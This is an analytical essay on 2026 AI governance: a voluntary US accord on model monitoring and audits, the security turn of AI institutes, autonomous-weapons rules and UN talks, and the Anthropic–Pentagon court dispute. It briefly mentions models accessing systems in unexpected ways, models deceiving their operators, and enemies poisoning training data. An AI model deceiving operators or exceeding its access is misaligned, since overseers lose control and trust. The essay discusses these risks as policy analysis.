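On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump that has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is the American government's most recent remedy, and it comes from neither safety research nor computer security. It is voluntary but "morally binding", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

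The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

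One purpose of the controls is to monitor alignment so that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as the White House put it in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A machine learning researcher would recognise misalignment as the cause and a security specialist would recognise unauthorised access as the harm, while the remedy is the kind a compliance officer would use.

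The accord looks much like the way American companies have had to check their accounts since the Enron scandal. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the managers of a listed company assess its internal controls, an outside auditor examines the accounts, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. The task force's chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, but he previously led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. Clayton's background may have made this remedy seem natural. But the companies signed the accord before Trump put him in charge of AI policy, and their own lawyers would have known the model just as well.

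Financial audits work partly because auditors follow common standards, sign public opinions and are inspected themselves. The December deadlines include no comparable requirements. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies set their own minimum standards. An AI company could therefore meet all five deadlines without learning anything new about its models. New York's bias audits had similar weaknesses, though that law at least prescribed a calculation and required employers to post the result.

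The accord could still be useful if the auditors see test results and security logs that companies have so far kept private. The auditors' access will depend on contracts the companies are negotiating in December 2026.

### The case for treating AI risk as national security

Few people dispute that a government should protect its citizens from weapons and serious crime, so an agency can hire experts on nerve agents without first settling an argument about values. An official who tests chatbots for bias has to decide what counts as a fair answer, and any choice will annoy somebody. After Lutnick's complaint about censorship, such an official in Washington would probably have been in political trouble.

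The turn to security may therefore have saved the American institute. Trump ended most of Biden's policy on advanced AI, but the institute's testing work continued under another name. MacKenzie, writing for ARI, attributed this to support from both parties, industry and the public. The institute might have survived under its old name, since companies valued having a single point of contact in government, but its supporters had good reason not to risk it.

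Access to classified knowledge is the strongest argument. The British plan relied on this argument before any minister spoke of turning to security, and no university or charity can offer a substitute for that access. But the argument applies to only some of the risks. Testing for racial bias doesn't require classified knowledge, and neither do most experiments on whether a model will deceive its operators.

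The security frame has brought less authority than one might expect. Trump's June 2026 order only asks companies to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators 30 days of early access to their models, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In Newsday, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

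### Secrecy, rivalry and rights

The British institute initially promised to make its work available to the world. In February 2025, ministers told Parliament that the institute would share its research with Britain's allies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It still publishes a good deal. The American government kept even its testing framework confidential in 2026, and in the coalition letter, ARI objected to giving officials priority access to new models through a confidential process.

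Some of this secrecy is necessary, but a government could publish which dangers it tests for, which companies take part and what happens when a model does badly, without helping anyone build a weapon. Exam boards similarly publish the syllabus and the pass mark while keeping their questions secret. Unless governments publish these details, outsiders can't tell whether the tests are demanding.

Rivalry between countries creates a conflict of interest. CAISI evaluates American models, acts as the industry's main contact in government, and is supposed to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. It also reports on Chinese competitors. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 may be accurate, and somebody should test a model that anyone can download. Kyle made that argument without mentioning competition, writing, "A security risk is a security risk, no matter where it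 comes from." But a foreign government has an obvious reason to doubt a safety warning from an agency with a mandate to secure American dominance. That doubt could matter a lot if the warning is about a danger that both countries need to act on.

The research institute AI Now (2025) worried about the British institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It thought the government was preparing to use advanced models for defence and national security despite the models' security weaknesses. The partnership could also help find such weaknesses before anyone relies on the models, so the objection is a stronger argument against careless adoption than against testing.

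Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was disappointed for a broader reason. He says in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* that the government appeared to be pivoting from safety towards national security. Kyle answered that other programmes deal with bias, but they don't replace the early access to the most advanced models that the institute could have offered. University researchers who study discrimination usually have to wait until a company releases a model, and by then businesses may already be building products on it. The institute had the models, the computers and staff who knew how to run large evaluations. Adding tests for bias would probably have cost little, so a shortage of money is not a convincing reason for ruling them out.

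## Military AI between reliability, human judgement and limits on use

The British and American institutes test whether a commercial model could help somebody build a weapon, but armed forces set their own rules for the AI they put into weapons. Officers want a weapon that works as intended and a commander who answers for it, and they see falling behind an opponent as a danger too. The Red Cross and many campaigners ask whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person. In 2026 diplomats debated that question in Geneva, while American courts heard a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over what the military may do with the company's models. Everyone involved cared about reliability, and they disagreed more about who may impose limits on whom.

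### What the Pentagon requires of a weapon

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The battery's operators could have stopped the launch, but they had little time and trusted the system's classification. An officer would blame the weapon that failed, the operators who weren't trained to doubt it, and the commanders responsible for both.

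The Department of Defense applied this way of thinking to autonomous weapons in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive that defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but the directive doesn't ban the weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Between these reviews, engineers check that the hardware and software meet the specification, and troops try the weapon in realistic conditions. The developers must also provide training and doctrine so that operators know what the weapon can't do.

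Some weapons do not go through the senior review. The main exemption is for human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship from sudden attack, a category that probably includes Patriot batteries. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) kept the wording on human judgement. One official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that this wording had been central to the American position at the United Nations, so changing it would have been very significant.

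American diplomats explained in 2018 that the "appropriate" level of human judgement varies with the weapon and the situation, and doesn't require manual control. On this reading, an officer who sends out a drone to attack any enemy radar in a certain area may have exercised enough judgement without knowing which radar it will hit. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision had missed a chance to clear up such ambiguities. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic added that the directive doesn't cover law enforcement or the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

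The reliability requirement could be very demanding if officials applied it strictly. Suppose that a weapon attacks the wrong target with probability *p*, and that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials. For testers to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below *p*, they need

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad n\ge\frac{3}{p}$$

Showing that fewer than one attack in 1,000 goes wrong takes about 3,000 faultless trials. The trials also have to resemble combat, where the enemy will try to fool the weapon. A software update may mean repeating them. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials decide how much evidence is enough.

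In July 2026 people still disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions for that reason. Meanwhile, fear of falling behind was pushing the government to act. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that President Trump told the military and the national security agencies in June to adopt AI faster. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, the highest level of operational command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for organising it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous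 Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

Militaries have a serious argument for fielding autonomous systems quickly. If an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, the drone is useless unless it can continue on its own. A commander who waits for 3,000 trials before using such a system may lose to an opponent who fielded one sooner.

### The humanitarian objection

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and allowing others to attack only things that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). A tank is military by nature, but a bridge becomes a lawful target only if an army is using it, which somebody has to judge.

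Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, also stresses responsibility. *Box V* (2026), its statement to the UN talks, welcomed draft wording under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Military officers would agree, since they too want a named person to answer for an attack.

The disagreement is clearest when a weapon works well. If trials showed that a drone mistook civilians for fighters half as often as soldiers do, an officer would see a good reason to use it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines might follow the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. Many campaigners would still object that it is wrong for someone to die because sensor readings matched a profile, when nobody made a decision about that person, and testing cannot answer this objection.

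Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that artillery already kills people whom the gunner never sees, but the gunner chooses where and when the shell will land. Someone who launches a drone to search for hours may not know where or when it will strike, and so can't easily tell whether a family will be standing next to the target. This second objection does depend on how the weapon behaves, and limits on its operating time and area could partly meet it.

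### Choosing words in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft from December 2025, required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the Americans' preferred word, judgement, with the campaigners' word, control. "Context-appropriate" leaves room for the directive's flexible standard. The draft was more specific elsewhere, requiring states to limit the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself, and to ensure that people could deactivate it in time.

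The experts had particular trouble defining the weapons. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will reported that the chair had restored the word "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". This worried delegates because a weapon would have to do all three to be covered. A government could argue that a drone looking for tanks hadn't identified anything by itself, since a soldier had told it what a tank looks like. The draft therefore added that a weapon is still covered when a person sets the parameters of the target.

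The experts adopted their report on 4 September 2026. In an unofficial UN transcript, the chair distinguishes between a group of targets that people have chosen and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The definition covers a drone that a soldier sends to destroy any tanks it finds, but the same drone could fall outside it if she sends it against one particular column of tanks.

Another change may have widened the definition. An earlier draft referred to "functionally integrated" components, but the final text refers to components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the old wording left out, for instance, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording, together with the word "capable", might cover sensors and software that could feed into an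 attack, even if they don't. The chair, however, thought the meaning hadn't changed.

Human Rights Watch (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. The table shows some of the report's changes, then those that states made at a conference in November.

| Subject | Earlier wording or proposal | Outcome | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable law, September | All international law | Only the laws of war | Leaves out human rights law |
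| Technical standards, September | Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Removed | No shared requirement to test for them |
| Ethics, September | A reference to ethical considerations | Removed | The campaigners' main objection has no place in the text |
| The task, November | "Negotiate" | "Elaborate" | No commitment to treaty negotiations |
| The result, November | A binding protocol | An "instrument" | Legal status left open |
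| Its content, November | "Prohibitions and restrictions" | Removed | No promise to ban anything |

The technical standards are the most surprising loss. The ICRC had urged states to keep them. The United States helped to weaken the text, although its own directive, as summarised by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), requires a weapon to show "reliability" under realistic conditions. American officials may object less to the standard than to an international duty to meet it, which other governments could invoke against them. A major power's wish to keep its freedom of action explains this better than a difference between professional frames does.

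Vague wording also made agreement possible. Turkey told the meeting in September that it could accept references to control and human judgement because it understood that they created no new legal standards. A campaigner can read the same references as recognising that humans must stay in control.

By then, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the parties to the convention, a majority. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. But at the November conference a single country could block any decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night as a series of concessions to Russia, whose delegation reportedly had no instructions to accept negotiations of any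 kind. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the same outcome. States will spend two more years trying to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement".

The consensus rule matters more than the choice of words. If a majority could decide, diplomats wouldn't have needed a verb that Russia could accept. States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, but Russia and the United States would probably not join.

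The European Union has left this problem to international talks. Its AI Act covers software that sorts job applicants, but exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those that help an army choose whom to kill. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

### Engineers and Project Maven

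Some of the people who build AI have tried to limit its military use themselves. In 2017 the Pentagon had far more drone footage than its analysts could watch, so it started Project Maven, which used image recognition to find people and vehicles in the video. Google supplied some of the software, and in 2018 several thousand of its employees signed a letter that began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war."

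Google's managers replied that the software only flagged images for a person to review. Under the military frame, this would answer much of the objection, because a human analyst still made the judgement. But the employees cared about what their work would contribute to, and a better detector also makes drone strikes easier. About a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

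The protest affected who did the work more than the work itself. Other contractors took over, and in 2024 the data company Palantir won a $480 million contract for a system that had grown out of Maven. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. By then it was competing for government business with companies that had no such pledge.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

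The 2026 dispute began differently, because Anthropic wanted to work with the military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and the company had an agreement worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025 the department asked it to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

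The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the emails that followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and didn't second-guess the department's military expertise. He made a different argument about surveillance. He thought AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

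Hegseth had already rejected this approach in his January strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". At a meeting on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, made the argument more fully. It argued that a company can decline the government's business but shouldn't embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", because elected officials, unlike Amodei, answer to the public for a war.

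That is a good argument against letting a supplier approve operations one by one. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and the department knew both limits before it used the product. The limits were also only contractual. According to the court, Anthropic could not enforce them by technical means or directly see what the military did with Claude.

The two sides were closer on reliability than they sounded. Directive 3000.09 would have required the department to test a Claude-based weapon before use, and such tests could have shown whether Amodei was right. But the department wanted to make that decision itself. Anthropic's ban was also stricter than American policy, because the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass review. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", an objection that tests can't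 settle.

When Anthropic refused to sign, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems. Days earlier, he had threatened to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to provide its services.

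Because the government used two different laws, two courts heard the case.

| | Federal district court, California | Court of Appeals, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government punished Anthropic for its public criticism | The secretary acted within the law and the Constitution |
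| Left in place | The department's freedom to choose its suppliers | The supply chain designation under the 2018 procurement law |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, noted that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, and relied on a lack of "trust". The appeals judges gave the secretary more latitude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they found "ample support" for the decision and held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October and that the case was still open in November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

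Professional background predicts people's positions poorly here. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. The two frames explain why the negotiations failed, but not why the department did not simply end the contract and buy another model. Trump's announcement, which called Anthropic "a radical left, woke company", suggests that politics was a large part of the reason. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for its position, since a reputation for caution helps it win customers and staff. However, it told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

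### Targeting, surveillance and biological weapons

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that the AI debate had overlooked the military's own use of commercial models. Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and Whittaker had helped organise the Maven protest at Google. They wrote that policymakers were preoccupied with the risk that AI would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This had drawn attention away from surveillance and targeting, where armies were already using AI and mistakes could kill civilians.

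Governments can require reports on models that use a great deal of computing power, and companies can block questions about viruses, but these remedies for the weapons problem don't help much with targeting. A fairly small model can search phone records for suspects, and a commercial model's training data contains personal information that could help identify people. Commercial models also make military systems more vulnerable, since an enemy could plant false material on public websites before a developer collects it for training. Khlaaf and her co-authors concluded that it may be necessary to keep military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

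Their case draws on how safety engineers work. An engineer certifies a braking system for a particular train, with known speeds and loads, and estimates how often it will fail. Nobody can do the same for a model that might draft a letter one day and rank bombing targets the next, unless someone first defines the task and the conditions.

Reports from Gaza show why targeting software matters even when a person approves every strike. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972*, citing intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a name and accepted an error rate of about 10%, which would mean up to 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database for cross-checking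 intelligence.

If the report is right, each attack formally included a human decision, but that decision may have added very little. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside most of the rules. Directive 3000.09 excludes systems that aren't weapons, and the UN definition covers attacks without human intervention. The UN definition's looser wording about components might still include some software that feeds an autonomous weapon. Lavender is a weaker example of the danger from commercial models, because nobody has shown that it was built on one. But the Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of commercial AI from Microsoft and OpenAI during the war.

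People who study biological risk have a strong case for giving it priority. Biosecurity researchers such as Kevin Esvelt of MIT argue that one release of an engineered virus could spread worldwide and kill millions, and that wider access to the necessary skills increases the number of people who could attempt it. A bad targeting system can kill thousands, but it doesn't copy itself as a virus does. Companies can also act against biological misuse by training models to refuse and by monitoring users, whereas they have little control over an army's targeting policy.

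The evidence for the biological danger has grown too. In a RAND test in early 2024, teams that planned a biological attack with a language model did no measurably better than teams with only the internet. In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. It scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Answering questions is easier than making a virus, but the score is still some evidence of the danger.

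The reply justifies work on biological risk without showing that targeting gets enough attention. Khlaaf and her co-authors are right that worry about biology shaped some rules. Under President Biden's 2023 order, reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological data began at a thousandth of the computing power set for other models. It is much less clear that this worry displaced rules for armies. The European Commission had already excluded military AI from its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021, before chatbots made biological misuse a prominent concern. Governments rarely want outside rules for their own forces, and they can agree on biological weapons more easily because a treaty has banned them since 1975. If anything distracted diplomats from targeting software, it was more likely the long argument over fully autonomous weapons.

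### What the budgets show

Official spending figures give only a rough idea of priorities. The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI in the 2024 fiscal year. For 2026 it presented a separate figure of $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. The 2026 figure includes airframes, engines and boats, so it can't be compared with the 2024 figure to measure growth in AI spending, but it does show that the Pentagon wants autonomous equipment in large quantities.

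There is no comparable total for spending on military AI testing. Each weapons programme pays for most of its own trials, and DARPA's GARD programme was research into defences against attempts to fool AI. A ratio of spending on weapons to spending on tests would therefore mostly reflect how accountants classify the work.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent testing office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office oversees realistic trials and reports to Congress on whether weapons work. Hegseth said it duplicated work done elsewhere in the department, and the armed services run their own trials. But the services also want the weapons they test, so Congress now has less independent evidence about whether an autonomous weapon is ready, and the military's own standard of reliability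 depends on that evidence.
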